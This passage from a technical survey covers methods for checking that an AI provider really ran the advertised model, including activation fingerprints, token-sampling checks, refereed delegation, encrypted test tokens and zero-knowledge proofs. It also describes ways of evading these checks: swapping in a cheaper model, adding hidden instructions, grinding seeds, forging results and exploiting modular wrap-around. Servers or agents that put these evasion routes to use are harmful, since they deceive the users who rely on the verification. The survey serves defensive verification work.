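
Only the batch size changes constantly, and recording it takes one whole number per step. The list covers only rounding, so a checker also needs the seed and the sampling settings.

The exact weights can be hard to obtain. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) reports on 198 published quantised models, none of which had a record of the compiler and processor settings used to make it. The researchers followed the published recipe for four of them and never got the same file, so a checker needs the deployed file itself.

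She doesn't need the same GPU, though. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several NVIDIA GPUs on an ordinary processor. For one part of a small Qwen model, with a 4,000-token input, all 71 million intermediate numbers matched those from the GPU. The program sometimes fails to match the H100 on short inputs, because NVIDIA's library can switch to a proprietary kernel that the program doesn't cover. With 100 tokens, about the length of the club's requests, 38 per cent of the numbers from one operation differed.

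An auditor can keep the cost down by checking a random sample. If a provider misreports a share p of its records, the chance of finding at least one false record among k is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If 0.1 per cent of the records are faulty, a random sample of 3,200 has a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Cankaya estimates that tens to hundreds of processors would be enough for such an audit, however much traffic the provider handles. He has in mind inspectors monitoring an AI treaty between rival states. A club member who doubts a single "Buy" would have to check that record herself, because the sample would probably leave it out.

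### TOPLOC: a fingerprint with a tolerance

A checker can also accept small differences and look for large ones. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, a peer-reviewed paper, do this with *activations*, the intermediate numbers that a model calculates on the way to each token. The last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, for example, produces 4,096 of them per token. The method works as follows:

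1. Once every 32 tokens, the provider picks the 128 largest activations in the last layer and notes the position and value of each. Large values survive rounding better than small ones, which often come from subtracting two nearly equal numbers.
2. The provider treats each position and value as a point and calculates a polynomial that passes through all 128 points, just as two points fix a line. It uses whole-number remainders so that this step adds no rounding of its own. The polynomial's coefficients and the divisor take 258 bytes. All the activations for 32 tokens would take 262 kilobytes.
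3. The checker runs her own copy of the model over the prompt and the finished answer, and picks her own 128 largest activations.
4. She evaluates the polynomial at each of her positions to recover the provider's value. If the provider didn't pick that position, she gets an unrelated number.
5. She compares the values. Every floating-point number has an exponent, which sets its scale, and a mantissa, which holds its digits. For 16-bit models, the answer fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ. It also fails if, where the exponents match, the mantissas differ by more than 10 on average or have a median difference above 8.

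The tests left a clear gap on both sides of the limit of 38:

| What the provider did | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Ran the right model on a different GPU set-up | At most 20 |
| Ran the right model with different attention software | At most 28 |
| Added a short hidden instruction to praise tacos | At least 67 |
| Added a hidden instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement | At least 95 |
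| Ran a different model | At least 125 |

The check detected when the provider used 16-bit arithmetic instead of the expected 32-bit, because the mantissas differed by at least 27,892 on average, against a limit of 256. Ong and colleagues report no errors in any of these tests, but they chose the limits after seeing results from some of the tests. Preliminary tests of 8-bit arithmetic showed only a small margin, and Karvonen and colleagues say that a single limit for all models fails to detect quantisation.

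*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes how a model's developers used TOPLOC to check the work of untrusted computers that contributed to the training. The checks ran up to 100 times as fast as generating the original output, and a computer that failed one lost its reward.

The fingerprint shows that the right model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it. A provider could let a small model write "Buy", run the advertised model over the finished text once, and send a perfect fingerprint. Ong and colleagues acknowledge this gap.

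### Checking the choice of each token

Karvonen and colleagues close the gap with a method called Token-DiFR, which checks whether the seed leads to the published token. Many servers choose a token by adding random noise to the model's score for each candidate and taking the highest total:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the score of token i, gᵢ is noise calculated from the seed, and T is the temperature, which controls how much chance matters. Suppose T is 1, "Buy" scores 1.00 and "Hold" scores 1.85, which gives them probabilities of about 30 and 70 per cent. If the noise adds 0.20 to "Buy" and 0.50 to "Hold", "Hold" wins by 2.35 to 1.20. If the provider returned "Buy", the checker would find a gap of 1.15, far more than rounding should cause.

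In tests on three open models, more than 98 per cent of the tokens from honest runs matched exactly. The method reliably detected a 4-bit copy within 300 tokens, but needed up to several thousand to detect subtler changes. For one model, it missed the smallest changes when the honest runs came from different types of GPU. A one-word answer therefore gives little evidence of whether the provider quantised the model. But if the quantised model gives the same word as the original from the same seed, the club makes the same trade.

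The seed has to come from someone with no stake in the answer. If the weights are public, a treasurer who picks the seed can try thousands at home until one produces "Buy", then send the provider a single genuine request with that seed. The club could instead derive the seed from a public randomness service. At temperature zero the seed doesn't matter, so anyone with the weights can already spot-check a provider. Karvonen and colleagues warn that a dishonest provider could run the right model only for temperature-zero requests.

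Activation-DiFR, the same paper's other method, compares compressed activations, as TOPLOC does, and also cannot tell who wrote the text. It detected a 4-bit quantized copy of the model from two tokens and sends 25 to 75 per cent less data than existing methods.

*SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a check for users who have no copy of the weights. A platform that connects users with providers trains two small networks. The provider applies one to the model's activations and returns the result. The user applies the other to this result and checks that the output matches a label calculated from the prompt and a secret the platform gave her. In tests, the method wrongly rejected honest providers 3.5 per cent of the time and accepted a smaller model less than 3 per cent of the time.

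The design fails if the provider knows the secret. Sun and colleagues found that a provider who could calculate the label could fabricate a passing result 99.9 per cent of the time without running any language model. In the club, the user is the treasurer, who knows the secret. He could presumably fabricate results in the same way, so the members would learn nothing from a successful check.

### Two hosts and a referee

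A member without a GPU could pay two companies to run the same request. If their answers differ, someone has to decide who is wrong. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) uses *refereed delegation*, in which a referee with little computing power makes that decision without rerunning the model.

Both hosts hash the data going into and out of each operation. The referee, who can be the member herself, finds the step where their records diverge, then the first operation within that step where they diverge. If the records match on this operation's inputs but not its output, she repeats the operation to see which host made the mistake. This takes about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model. If the records differ on the inputs, she can trace those back to the model's weights or to an earlier operation on which the records match.

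The member gets the right answer as long as one host is honest, however many are dishonest. The hosts share a seed, unlike notaries that each witness a separate session, so honest hosts get the same output as long as they round the same way. To make the rounding match, Arun and colleagues wrote RepOps, a library that fixes the order of additions on every GPU. It roughly doubled the running time of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, so two hosts together do about four times the work of one ordinary run. RepOps supports only 32-bit arithmetic on a single GPU, which rules out the largest models. Allen and colleagues describe an alternative, TAO, that tolerates normal rounding differences during a dispute. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also claims security with one honest verifier, for networks in which anyone can offer computing power.

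If every host returns the same false answer, the member accepts it because no dispute arises. Arun and colleagues warn that hosts may also fail together, for instance because they rent from the same data centre.

### Checks that hide the prompt

A provider that computes on encrypted prompts can't tell a test from a real question. The preprint *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) uses this to check the provider. The client hides three test tokens at random places in the prompt and prevents them and the real text from influencing each other. A trusted party has already calculated the right model's scores for these tokens, and the client compares the provider's scores with them. Honest runs differed from the trusted scores by at most 11 on the preprint's scale, while the closest substitute, a copy of the model with one extra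 training step, differed by 471.

A lazy provider that skips one random token from a 128-token prompt with three test tokens avoids detection 98 per cent of the time. To catch this, a stronger version adds one of 100 secret noise patterns to the real tokens, and a small network recovers the pattern from the output. A provider that skips a token has at most a 1 per cent chance of guessing the pattern.

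Honest providers may fail this version too often. The network identifies the pattern correctly about 99 per cent of the time, and the client accepts only if the network is correct at every position. If errors were independent, an honest provider would fail on a 128-token prompt 72 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99¹²⁸). Errors may well cluster in the same runs, which would lower this figure, but the preprint doesn't report how often complete honest runs fail.

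The encryption method, SIGMA, splits the computation between two parties that must not collude. With the stronger version of the check, one token from Llama 2 7B took 22 seconds, compared with 370 seconds for zkLLM, a system that produces cryptographic proofs. A hundred tokens took about 38 minutes, compared with ten hours for zkLLM.

*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes a protocol in which two servers run a model and neither learns the prompt. The client checks the result using data that the model's owner publishes alongside the weights. The protocol tolerates any cheating by the servers except collusion. A client needs 179 megabytes of storage to use Llama 2 70B through the protocol, compared with 140 gigabytes to run it locally. The paper, a preprint, reports that the protocol is 11 to 14 times faster than SIGMA, based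 on the developers' own measurements.

In both schemes the client does the checking, so the treasurer could announce that the check succeeded whether or not it did. The schemes would help a member who asks the question herself more than one who reads the record later.

### Who could use these methods?

The table shows what each method requires and whom the reader has to trust in addition to the parties already in the record.

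| Method | Who needs the weights, besides the original host | Who sees the prompt, besides the client and the host | Who needs the seed | New trusted role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recomputation | Checker | Checker | Checker | Checker |
| TOPLOC | Checker | Checker | Nobody | Checker |
| Token-DiFR | Checker | Checker | Checker | Checker, and whoever picks the seed |
| SVIP | Platform, to train its networks | Nobody | Nobody | Platform |
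| Verde | The other hosts | The other hosts | All hosts | Referee, if not the reader; the hosts only if all are dishonest |
| Hidden test tokens | Whoever prepares the expected scores | Nobody, and the host can't read it | Client, who draws the tokens | Whoever prepares the scores; the computing parties if they collude |
| Two servers | Second server | Nobody, and neither server can read it | Whoever draws the tokens | Model's owner; the servers if they collude |

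A member who recomputes an answer herself doesn't add another party that must be trusted. She can do this for an open-weight model if the provider discloses its hidden prompt, seed and sampling method. She could rent a GPU for the few minutes it takes.

Every method in the table requires a closed model's owner to share the weights with someone. Karvonen and colleagues say that outsiders can't use their methods on such models. The owner could give the weights to an auditor under contract, but the club would then have to trust the auditor, who could also read its prompts. Members would receive only the auditor's signed report.

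*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a way for an ordinary client to check a closed model. The provider records the state of the computation at intervals. The client has a TEE rerun the computation between two of these records and checks that the results match within a tolerance. This gives the client an independent recomputation without an appointed auditor, but the client has to trust the hardware again, which is risky if the TEE is in the provider's own data centre. If a separate cloud company owns the TEE, the provider has to trust that company with the model's weights.

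## What would a proof have to state to replace trust in the host?

A proof of inference would let a member check a closed model's answer without having its weights, because the provider does the extra work. What she learns depends on the statement the proof establishes. For example, the statement "Some language model answered 'Buy'" would be true of almost any substitute model.

### The full statement

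Solberg's definition for *Sable* covers most of what the club needs. It states that a committed model, given this whole prompt and a seed the host did not choose, produced this whole reply under a stated sampling and stopping rule.

To make this precise, let K be the published commitment to the weights W, x the prompt, and n a *nonce*, a random number that the client uses only once. The policy consists of the temperature, a maximum length G and a list of stop tokens, which end a reply. The seed is

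r = H(n, K, H(x), policy)

where H is a hash function. The proof must then establish that every token yₜ of the reply is the one that the procedure F yields from W, x, r and the tokens before yₜ. It must also establish that no token before the last is a stop token, and that the reply either ends with a stop token or is G tokens long.

Once all of these are fixed, only one reply can satisfy the statement, so it no longer matters what the inference host did. Even if the host bought the answer from a competitor, the members would still have exactly the answer that the advertised model gives. Song (2026) makes a similar point in *FlashProve-Next*, a preprint about proofs for closed commercial models. Such a proof shows that the provider holds a correct record of the computation, but not which GPU did the work.

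Each part of the statement blocks a particular kind of cheating:

| Part left out | What the server could then do | How the club could get a false "Buy" |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment to the weights | Prove that a cheaper model gave the reply | The cheaper model overlooks a price rise |
| Tables and rounding rules | Put the right weights through a different calculation | An altered table raises the probability of "Buy" |
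| Tokenisation | Convert the text to tokens in its own way and drop some | The model never reads the rule about a cash reserve |
| Hidden prompt | Add instructions ahead of the request | The model reads that it should prefer action to caution |
| Seed | Pick the random numbers | The server tries seeds until one gives "Buy" |
| Stopping rule | Cut a correct reply short | "Buy? No, Hold" becomes "Buy" |
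| Client's nonce | Send an old reply with its old, valid proof | The club receives last month's "Buy" |

Tokenisation is on the list because the proof concerns the numbers a model reads, which stand for pieces of text. In *Sable*, the client converts the text herself. She must also receive the provider's hidden prompt, because her software rejects a proof about a longer sequence than the one she knows. Song lets the provider keep the prompt secret but makes it part of the published commitment. The members would then know that the same hidden instructions apply every morning, but not what they are.

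The "whole reply" has to include any working that a reasoning model writes before its answer. Otherwise the provider could shorten the working and prove only the answer.

The choice of seed needs care even with a nonce. As with Token-DiFR, the club should take n from a public randomness service instead of letting the treasurer pick it. In Song's design, the sampling also depends on a random number from the server, and Song acknowledges that the design does not prevent a provider from trying several. If "Buy" has a probability of 0.3, a provider would need between three and four tries on average to get it. A server can also refuse to answer until a client sends a nonce that gives the output the provider wants. Solberg suggests that clients count the refusals.

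Most existing systems prove less than the full statement. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proved runs of GPT-2, a small early language model, while keeping its parameters private. According to *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026), zkGPT covered a single token, whereas DeepProve covers every token of a reply. FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026, also checks a single token by default, according to Solberg. An option checks every token by a looser test, but it doesn't check random sampling, and a reply that the server has cut short passes as a complete one.

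### Checking a matrix product without repeating it

Most of the arithmetic in a language model consists of matrix products. A verifier can check one of these far more cheaply than she can calculate it. Suppose the server claims that C = AB, where

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]

The verifier picks a vector, say v = (1, 3), and multiplies both sides by it. On the left,

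Cv = (19 + 22 × 3, 43 + 50 × 3) = (85, 193)

On the right, she calculates Bv = (23, 31) and then A(Bv) = (23 + 2 × 31, 3 × 23 + 4 × 31) = (85, 193), without ever multiplying A by B. The two sides agree. If the server had changed the 50 to 51, the second entry on the left would be 196 instead of 193, and she would reject the claim.

For matrices this small, the check takes more work than repeating the product. But the work of checking grows with the square of the matrix's width, while the work of computing the product grows with the cube. At a width of 5,120, as in one of the models Solberg tested, the check takes 79 million multiplications and the product takes 134 billion.

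An unlucky vector can miss the error. With v = (1, 0), the false 51 would be multiplied by zero. To bound this risk, proof systems work in a *finite field*: they keep only the remainder of each number after division by a prime, p. If C is wrong, the difference C − AB has a row d that is not all zeros. The check misses the error in that row only if

d₁v₁ + d₂v₂ + … + dₘvₘ = 0

Suppose d₂ is not zero. For any values of the other entries of v, exactly one of the p possible values of v₂ makes the sum zero. With a random v, the check therefore accepts a false product with probability at most 1/p.

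*Sable* uses p = 2,130,706,433, close to 2³¹, so the risk would be about one in two billion. This is too high when a cheat can retry in private, so *Sable* draws most of its random numbers from a larger field with about 2¹²⁴ elements.

The bound holds only if the server fixes C before it learns v. A server that knew v = (1, 3) in advance could replace the row (43, 50) with (46, 49), which also gives 193.

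### Sumcheck: from matrices to single numbers

The verifier in this example needs all of A and B. In a language model, one of them usually holds weights that she may not have, and the other holds numbers from the middle of the computation. With *sumcheck*, a method used since the early 1990s, she needs only one value from each.

It begins by turning each matrix into a formula. Number the rows and columns 0 and 1, and define

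C(i, j) = 19(1 − i)(1 − j) + 22(1 − i)j + 43i(1 − j) + 50ij

When i and j are 0 or 1, this gives the entries of C. But the formula also has a value at other points, such as C(2, 3) = 100. With the same construction for A and B, a correct product satisfies

C(i, j) = A(i, 0)B(0, j) + A(i, 1)B(1, j)

for all i and j. The check then runs as follows:

1. The verifier picks i = 2 and j = 3 at random, and the server claims that C(2, 3) = 100.
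2. The server sends the polynomial g(k) = A(2, k)B(k, 3), which works out as (5 + k)(8 + 2k) = 40 + 18k + 2k².
3. The verifier confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100.
4. She picks k = 4 at random and calculates g(4) = 144.
5. The server uses its commitments to A and B to prove that A(2, 4) = 9 and B(4, 3) = 16. Their product is 144, so she accepts.

If the server had used 51, it would have had to claim C(2, 3) = 106. The true g adds up to 100, so the server would need a different polynomial, such as 43 + 18k + 2k². This adds up to 106 but gives 147 at k = 4, while the commitments still give 144. Two different quadratic polynomials agree at two points at most, so the probability that the server escapes detection in this step is at most 2/p. The risk that the error does not show up at i and j is similarly small.

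For larger matrices, the two sides write the position k in binary and repeat steps 2 to 4 for each binary digit. Each round halves the number of terms in the sum, so a width of 5,120 takes 13 rounds. The error is at most 13 × 2 divided by the size of the field, or about 2⁻¹¹⁹ in *Sable's* larger field.

The server still has to justify two values. It proves the value from the weight matrix by *opening* the published commitment at that point. The other value comes from the output of an earlier step in the model, so the server justifies it with another sumcheck. *Sable* repeats this process backward through the model, starting at the answer and ending at the prompt, which the verifier already knows.

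To make the openings possible, Solberg treats each column of weights as the coefficients of a polynomial and records the polynomial's value at twice as many points as the column has weights. Two columns that differ in a single weight then have different values at more than half of these points. The server hashes the values into the commitment, and the verifier inspects 153 random places to check that the server's claims match its commitment.

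### Lookups for softmax and normalisation

Some steps in a language model involve more than adding and multiplying. *Softmax* uses the exponential function to turn scores into proportions. *Normalisation* divides a row of numbers by their typical size, which requires a square root. Proof systems handle such functions with a public table of inputs and outputs, and the server proves that every pair it used appears in the table.

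*LogUp*, the method in *Sable*, does this for millions of entries at once. Suppose that the table contains 3, 5 and 7, and the computation used 3, 5 and 3. The server commits to how often it used each entry (twice, once and never). The verifier then picks a random Z and checks that

1/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 5) + 1/(Z − 3) = 2/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 5) + 0/(Z − 7)

If the server had used a 4, the left side would contain 1/(Z − 4), and no counts on the right could make the two sides equal except for a few values of Z. To look up an input together with its output, the server first combines them into one number using another random multiplier.

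For softmax, the server subtracts each score from the largest score in the row and looks up the exponential of the result. The table has no entries for negative differences, so the lookup fails if the server uses a maximum that is too small. A separate lookup shows that the maximum it used is one of the scores in the row.

For normalisation, sumcheck proves the sum of the squares. The server scales this sum by a power of four to bring it into a fixed range and looks up the reciprocal square root of the result.

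### Why the numbers must not wrap around

Arithmetic modulo p works like a clock with p hours. On a clock with 101 hours, 138 and 37 are the same time. A proof system that checks an equation only modulo p can therefore accept an equation that is false for ordinary whole numbers.

A server can exploit this when it rounds. Suppose it has to divide 37 by 8 and drop the remainder. It can prove the correct answer, 4, by showing that 37 = 8 × 4 + 5 and that the remainder, 5, is between 0 and 7. But 8 × 17 + 2 = 138, which equals 37 modulo 101, so the server could also claim that the answer is 17, with a remainder of 2, and pass both checks. To prevent this false claim, the server must also be required to prove that its answer is at most 11. The calculation then stays below 101, because 8 × 11 + 7 = 95.

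Language models leave little room for such calculations. A sum of 2¹⁵ products of 8-bit integers can reach 2²⁹. This fits below *Sable's* p, which is just under 2³¹, but multiplying the sum by four can take it past p.

In Solberg's normalisation example, the squares in a row add up to 130,050, and multiplying that sum by 2¹⁴ gives p + 32,767. Without a further bound, a server could use the remainder, 32,767, as though the squares added up to about 2. *Sable* keeps both sides of every equation below p. In one of Solberg's tests, a forgery that exploited a missing bound changed every token that a small model generated. The finished verifier rejects the forgery.

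The lookup counts can wrap around too. If a server uses a forbidden value a exactly p times, the left side of the LogUp equation gains p/(Z − a), which is zero modulo p. A *Sable* proof for a sequence of 16,384 tokens contains about 700 billion lookups, more than 300 times p, so this attack would be feasible if the proof checked them all together. *Sable* instead divides them into groups of at most 2³⁰ and counts each group separately.

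A missing bound is easy to overlook, so it makes sense to have a computer check the argument. The FlashProve team proved its protocol's security in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, and wrote a slow reference verifier in the same language. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports Anthropic's caution that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code may not match, and that somebody has to compare them by hand.

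### Removing the live questioner

In the proofs described so far, the verifier asks the server random questions while the server produces the proof. A member who reads the club's record months later didn't ask any questions herself, and she can't rely on the treasurer to have chosen his questions at random.

The *Fiat–Shamir transform* solves this problem by replacing the questions with hashes. Whenever the server needs a random number, it hashes the statement and everything it has committed to so far, and uses the result. A verifier can recompute each number later. In the matrix example, v would come from a hash that covers C. If the server then replaced (43, 50) with (46, 49), the hash would change, and the new v would almost certainly expose the error. *Sable* derives about half a million numbers this way for a sequence of 4,096 tokens.

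The result is a file that convinces anyone, including people who took no part in producing it. The argument assumes that the hash function behaves like a source of random numbers, which cryptographers widely accept but can't prove.

A server can still change its commitments repeatedly in the hope of getting favorable hashes. Solberg slows this down by requiring the server to solve a puzzle at each of the two points where the proof is weakest. One puzzle takes about 2,000 hash calculations and the other about a billion. An honest server solves each puzzle once, but a cheating server has to solve the puzzle again for every attempt.

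### The integer surrogate and its price

All of this works on whole numbers, but providers usually run their models in floating-point arithmetic. Simulating floating-point arithmetic inside a proof could make proving more than 1,200 times slower, according to *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (Yoon, Zhang and Liao, 2026). Most developers therefore prove an *integer surrogate*, a version of the model rewritten in exact integer arithmetic.

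Solberg compared three surrogates with their 16-bit originals. The table's second column shows how often both versions rate the same token as most likely to come next in WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The other columns give scores on MMLU and on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Same top token | MMLU, original | MMLU, surrogate | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, surrogate |
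|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.3 | 83.2 | 81.8 | 88.6 | 88.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.4 | 81.8 | 80.4 | 93.9 | 92.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 88.7 | 79.6 | 78.0 | 92.7 | 91.4 |

The surrogate of Qwen2.5-32B picks a different token from the original at about one position in seven, yet no model loses more than 1.6 points on MMLU. Both can be true because many of the changed tokens are about as good as the ones they replace. Accuracy at predicting the article's next token falls only from 62.0 per cent for the original Qwen2.5-32B to 60.4 per cent for the surrogate.

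The loss is still larger than for ordinary 8-bit versions of the same models, which agree with the originals at 92 to 96 per cent of positions. A surrogate can also behave differently from the original in ways a test score does not show. On GSM8K, the surrogate of Qwen3-32B began 527 of its 1,319 answers in a step-by-step style, compared with 92 for the original.

The comparable figures for FlashProve are better. Its surrogate of Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, picks a different token from the 16-bit model at 6.8 per cent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 per cent in another. But Solberg, who has a competing system, points out that FlashProve's developers ran no task benchmarks.

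Developers disagree about which parts of the computation lose the most accuracy. Yoon and colleagues simulated surrogates of nine models and found that the numbers a model calculates as it runs need more precision than its weights. In several large models, the main source of loss was the square-root table used for normalisation, and refining only that table restored nearly all of the lost quality. Solberg tested exact normalisation of queries and keys in one Qwen3 model and found almost no loss from that step. Queries and keys are the numbers a model compares to decide which earlier tokens matter. For Qwen2.5-32B, he recovered 37 per cent of the loss in prediction quality by storing them in 12 bits instead of 8.

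The two studies tested different designs. *Sable* scales each sum into a fixed range before the table lookup, which may explain why normalisation causes it fewer problems. Yoon and colleagues still calculated attention scores in floating point, so their simulation could miss part of the loss that Solberg measured.

Song's more basic objection to surrogates is that providers don't run them. If a provider answers with its floating-point model and then tries to prove the answer with the surrogate, the two will sometimes disagree, leaving an honest provider without a valid proof. FlashProve has this limitation. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) explains that FlashProve's proofs cover the integer version without random sampling, so a floating-point answer could differ from what they cover.

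The provider can avoid the mismatch by serving the surrogate itself. Solberg wrote software that does this for Qwen2.5-32B. With 32 requests at once, it generated text at 79 per cent of the speed of an ordinary 8-bit version, but took 2.7 times as long to process the prompts. The club could accept such a service if its members judge the surrogate as a model in its own right, because a proof would establish only that the surrogate answered "Buy", not what the original would have said.

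### When the proof must hide the weights

With a closed model, the proof must be zero-knowledge, because each opening of the commitment otherwise reveals a little about the weights.

Solberg's estimate of how many *Sable* proofs would give away a model follows from the way he builds the commitment. Any 2²³ values of a polynomial with 2²³ coefficients determine it, and therefore a column of 2²³ weights. The commitment holds 2²⁴ values for such a column, in 2²² groups of four. Every proof reveals 153 random groups, so after T proofs an observer expects to have seen a share of

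1 − e^(−153T/2²²)

of the groups. The share reaches one half, which is enough to calculate the whole column, when T = 2²² × ln 2 / 153, or about 19,000. A service that published one proof per second would give away its model in less than six hours.

Song notes that adding fresh random noise to each proof doesn't help, because the verifier still has to see the same fixed values. FlashProve adds enough randomness to the commitment itself to cover about 16 million requests. According to Infobae, the provider must then make a new commitment. Song instead keeps the opened values inside the zero-knowledge proof, which shows that they match the commitment without revealing them. Song claims that this removes the limit on requests.

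Closed weights also weaken the protection against wrapping around. *Sable's* bounds assume that every weight lies between −127 and 127. Anyone can confirm this for a public model, but the owner of a closed one could commit to weights large enough to push the sums past p. Solberg proposes that the owner prove the range of the weights once for each release, but he hasn't built this. Song's design includes such a proof.

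Prompts may need to be kept private too. *Sable's* verifier must see the full request, so the treasurer couldn't redact the club's cash balance. If a provider proved several customers' requests together, each customer would learn something about the others' prompts.

A zero-knowledge proof can still leak information. FlashProve hides the weights but not the model's architecture, and Anthropic warns that proving time might reveal something about the weights. Song adds that if the surrogate breaks down only for certain hidden intermediate values, a customer could send many prompts and learn about those values from which proofs fail. *Sable's* surrogates never broke down in Solberg's tests on 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text and 160 deliberately awkward sequences, but he cautions that an attacker who knows the weights could search for an input that breaks them.

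## How large a model can be proved today, and at what cost?

Anthropic's FlashProve proves replies from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400.7 billion parameters, on a single GPU. Maverick is a *mixture of experts*, which means that much of its network is divided into blocks called experts and each token passes through only a few of them. A proof therefore has to cover about 16 billion parameters per token. Solberg used *Sable* to prove *dense* models with about 32 billion parameters. A dense model uses every parameter for every token, so his proofs cover about twice as many parameters per token as FlashProve's.

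Both systems are much faster than their predecessors. As recently as February 2026, Pal and colleagues, citing zkLLM, put the overhead of zero-knowledge verification at thousands of times ordinary inference. The overhead of the newest systems is between about 40 and 200 times, depending on how it is measured.

### Earlier systems

zkLLM, from 2024, took 803 seconds to prove a 2,048-token run of Llama 2 13B on one A100, an older Nvidia data-centre GPU, according to Solberg's comparison. It also needed 986 seconds, once per model, to commit to the weights. zkGPT, which Qu and colleagues presented in 2025, handled a far smaller model. It proved GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, in 21.8 seconds on a 16-core processor.

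Gailly and colleagues argue that neither zkLLM nor zkGPT proved a complete reply. They say zkLLM covers only components of the computation, such as softmax, and zkGPT covers only a single token. Solberg, however, treats zkLLM's 803 seconds as the time for the whole model. The difference matters because proofs of separate components establish an answer only if they also show that each component takes the previous one's output as its input.

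DeepProve, Gailly and colleagues' system, proves about 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, an open model from Google. Verification takes between 1 and 3.7 seconds. The developers reached 1,855 tokens per minute by splitting the work across several machines.

*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) also splits the work, proving each layer separately and linking the proofs with hashes. The proofs are small, at about 83 kilobytes for a 12-layer model. But Wang measured the full proof of a layer only up to a width of 128 numbers per token, where one layer took 94 seconds on a CPU. At a width of 256, the calculation ran out of memory. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers with a width of 768, and Wang projects that proving all of them would take about 14 minutes on one GPU or two minutes on twelve. That projection assumes that a GPU would speed up the slowest step by a factor of 15 to 30.

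Anthropic compares FlashProve with a system called VerInf. Infobae reports, from Anthropic's technical paper, that VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with Llama 4 Maverick, or about 51 seconds per token. FlashProve takes about 9 milliseconds per token when it works on many requests at once.

### Fitting the computation on one GPU

A prover has to commit to nearly every intermediate number in the computation, and there are too many to fit in a GPU's memory. For a sequence of 16,384 tokens, *Sable* produces about 600 billion of them. At four bytes each, they would fill 2.4 terabytes, but Solberg's GPU has 96 gigabytes of memory.

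*Sable* therefore works on one layer at a time. It calculates the layer's numbers, commits to them and discards most of them. On a second pass, it recalculates each layer's numbers when the proof needs them. The extra calculation is small compared with the proof. Solberg also saved time by recording the GPU's operations for one layer and replaying them for the others, which have the same structure. At one stage of development, this cut the time for 4,096 tokens from 133 to 106 seconds.

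FlashProve likewise loads the weights in layer-sized pieces. According to Help Net Security, it can run on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory and about 290 gigabytes of system memory. Anthropic used eight such GPUs to serve the same model at full speed.

The table compares the systems. All the measurements come from their developers, in some cases by way of Solberg's comparison.

| System | Model | Tokens | Hardware | Proving time | Proof size | Time to verify | Zero-knowledge? | What the proof covers |
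|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2 13B | 2,048 | One A100 GPU | 803 s | – | – | Yes | Disputed: the whole model or only components |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | 1, according to Gailly and colleagues | 16-core processor | 21.8 s | – | – | Yes | One token |
| DeepProve (2026) | GPT-2; Gemma 3 | Whole replies | – | 0.34 s per token; 0.70 s per token | – | 1 to 3.7 s | Yes | Every token of the reply |
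| NanoZK (2026) | One layer of width 128 | – | Processor | 94 s | About 6 KB | About 2 s | Yes | One layer |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | 19 s | No | The whole reply, with sampling and stopping |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick | 24 requests of 1,024 | One H100 GPU | 223 s | 18.8 MB per request | 17 to 21 s | Yes | By default, one token per request |

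*Sable's* time excludes the commitment to the weights, which the owner computes once per model, and about 24 minutes of compiling software on a new machine. FlashProve's time excludes its commitment to the weights, which takes 39 minutes.

Proving time depends on the length of each sequence as well as the total number of tokens. *Sable* proved four sequences of 4,096 tokens together in 253 seconds, but took 398 seconds to prove one sequence of 16,384. A language model compares each token with all the tokens before it, so the single long sequence involves about four times as many comparisons as the four short ones. In Solberg's tests, a sequence of 32,768 tokens did not fit on the GPU.

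### What "110 tokens per second" counts

To compare models of different sizes, Solberg divides the proving time by the number of tokens and by the number of parameters that each token uses. For FlashProve, this gives

223 s ÷ (24 × 1,024 tokens × 16.15 billion parameters) ≈ 0.56 picoseconds

Multiplying 0.56 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) by 16.15 billion parameters gives about 9 milliseconds per token, or 111 tokens per second. This agrees with the 110 tokens per second in press reports, as expected, because both figures come from Anthropic's measurements.

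On the same scale, zkLLM takes 30.2 picoseconds and *Sable* takes 0.48 to 0.75 for Qwen2.5-32B. *Sable* is 40 to 64 times faster, though some of the gain comes from a newer GPU with 3.5 times as many cores. *Sable* also doesn't do the work of hiding the weights.

*Sable* takes much longer per active parameter on a mixture-of-experts model than on a dense one. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters per token, it takes between 3.4 and 6.3 picoseconds per active parameter. Solberg explains that attention and the commitment to the weights don't shrink when a token uses fewer experts. Dividing by all 30.5 billion parameters instead gives 0.68 picoseconds for 4,096 tokens, almost the same as for the dense model.

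FlashProve's 110 tokens per second are mostly input tokens that the model reads. Each request fills a 1,024-token window, and the default proof checks only the one output token that comes next. A batch of 24 requests therefore yields 24 checked tokens in 223 seconds, or one per 9.3 seconds of GPU time.

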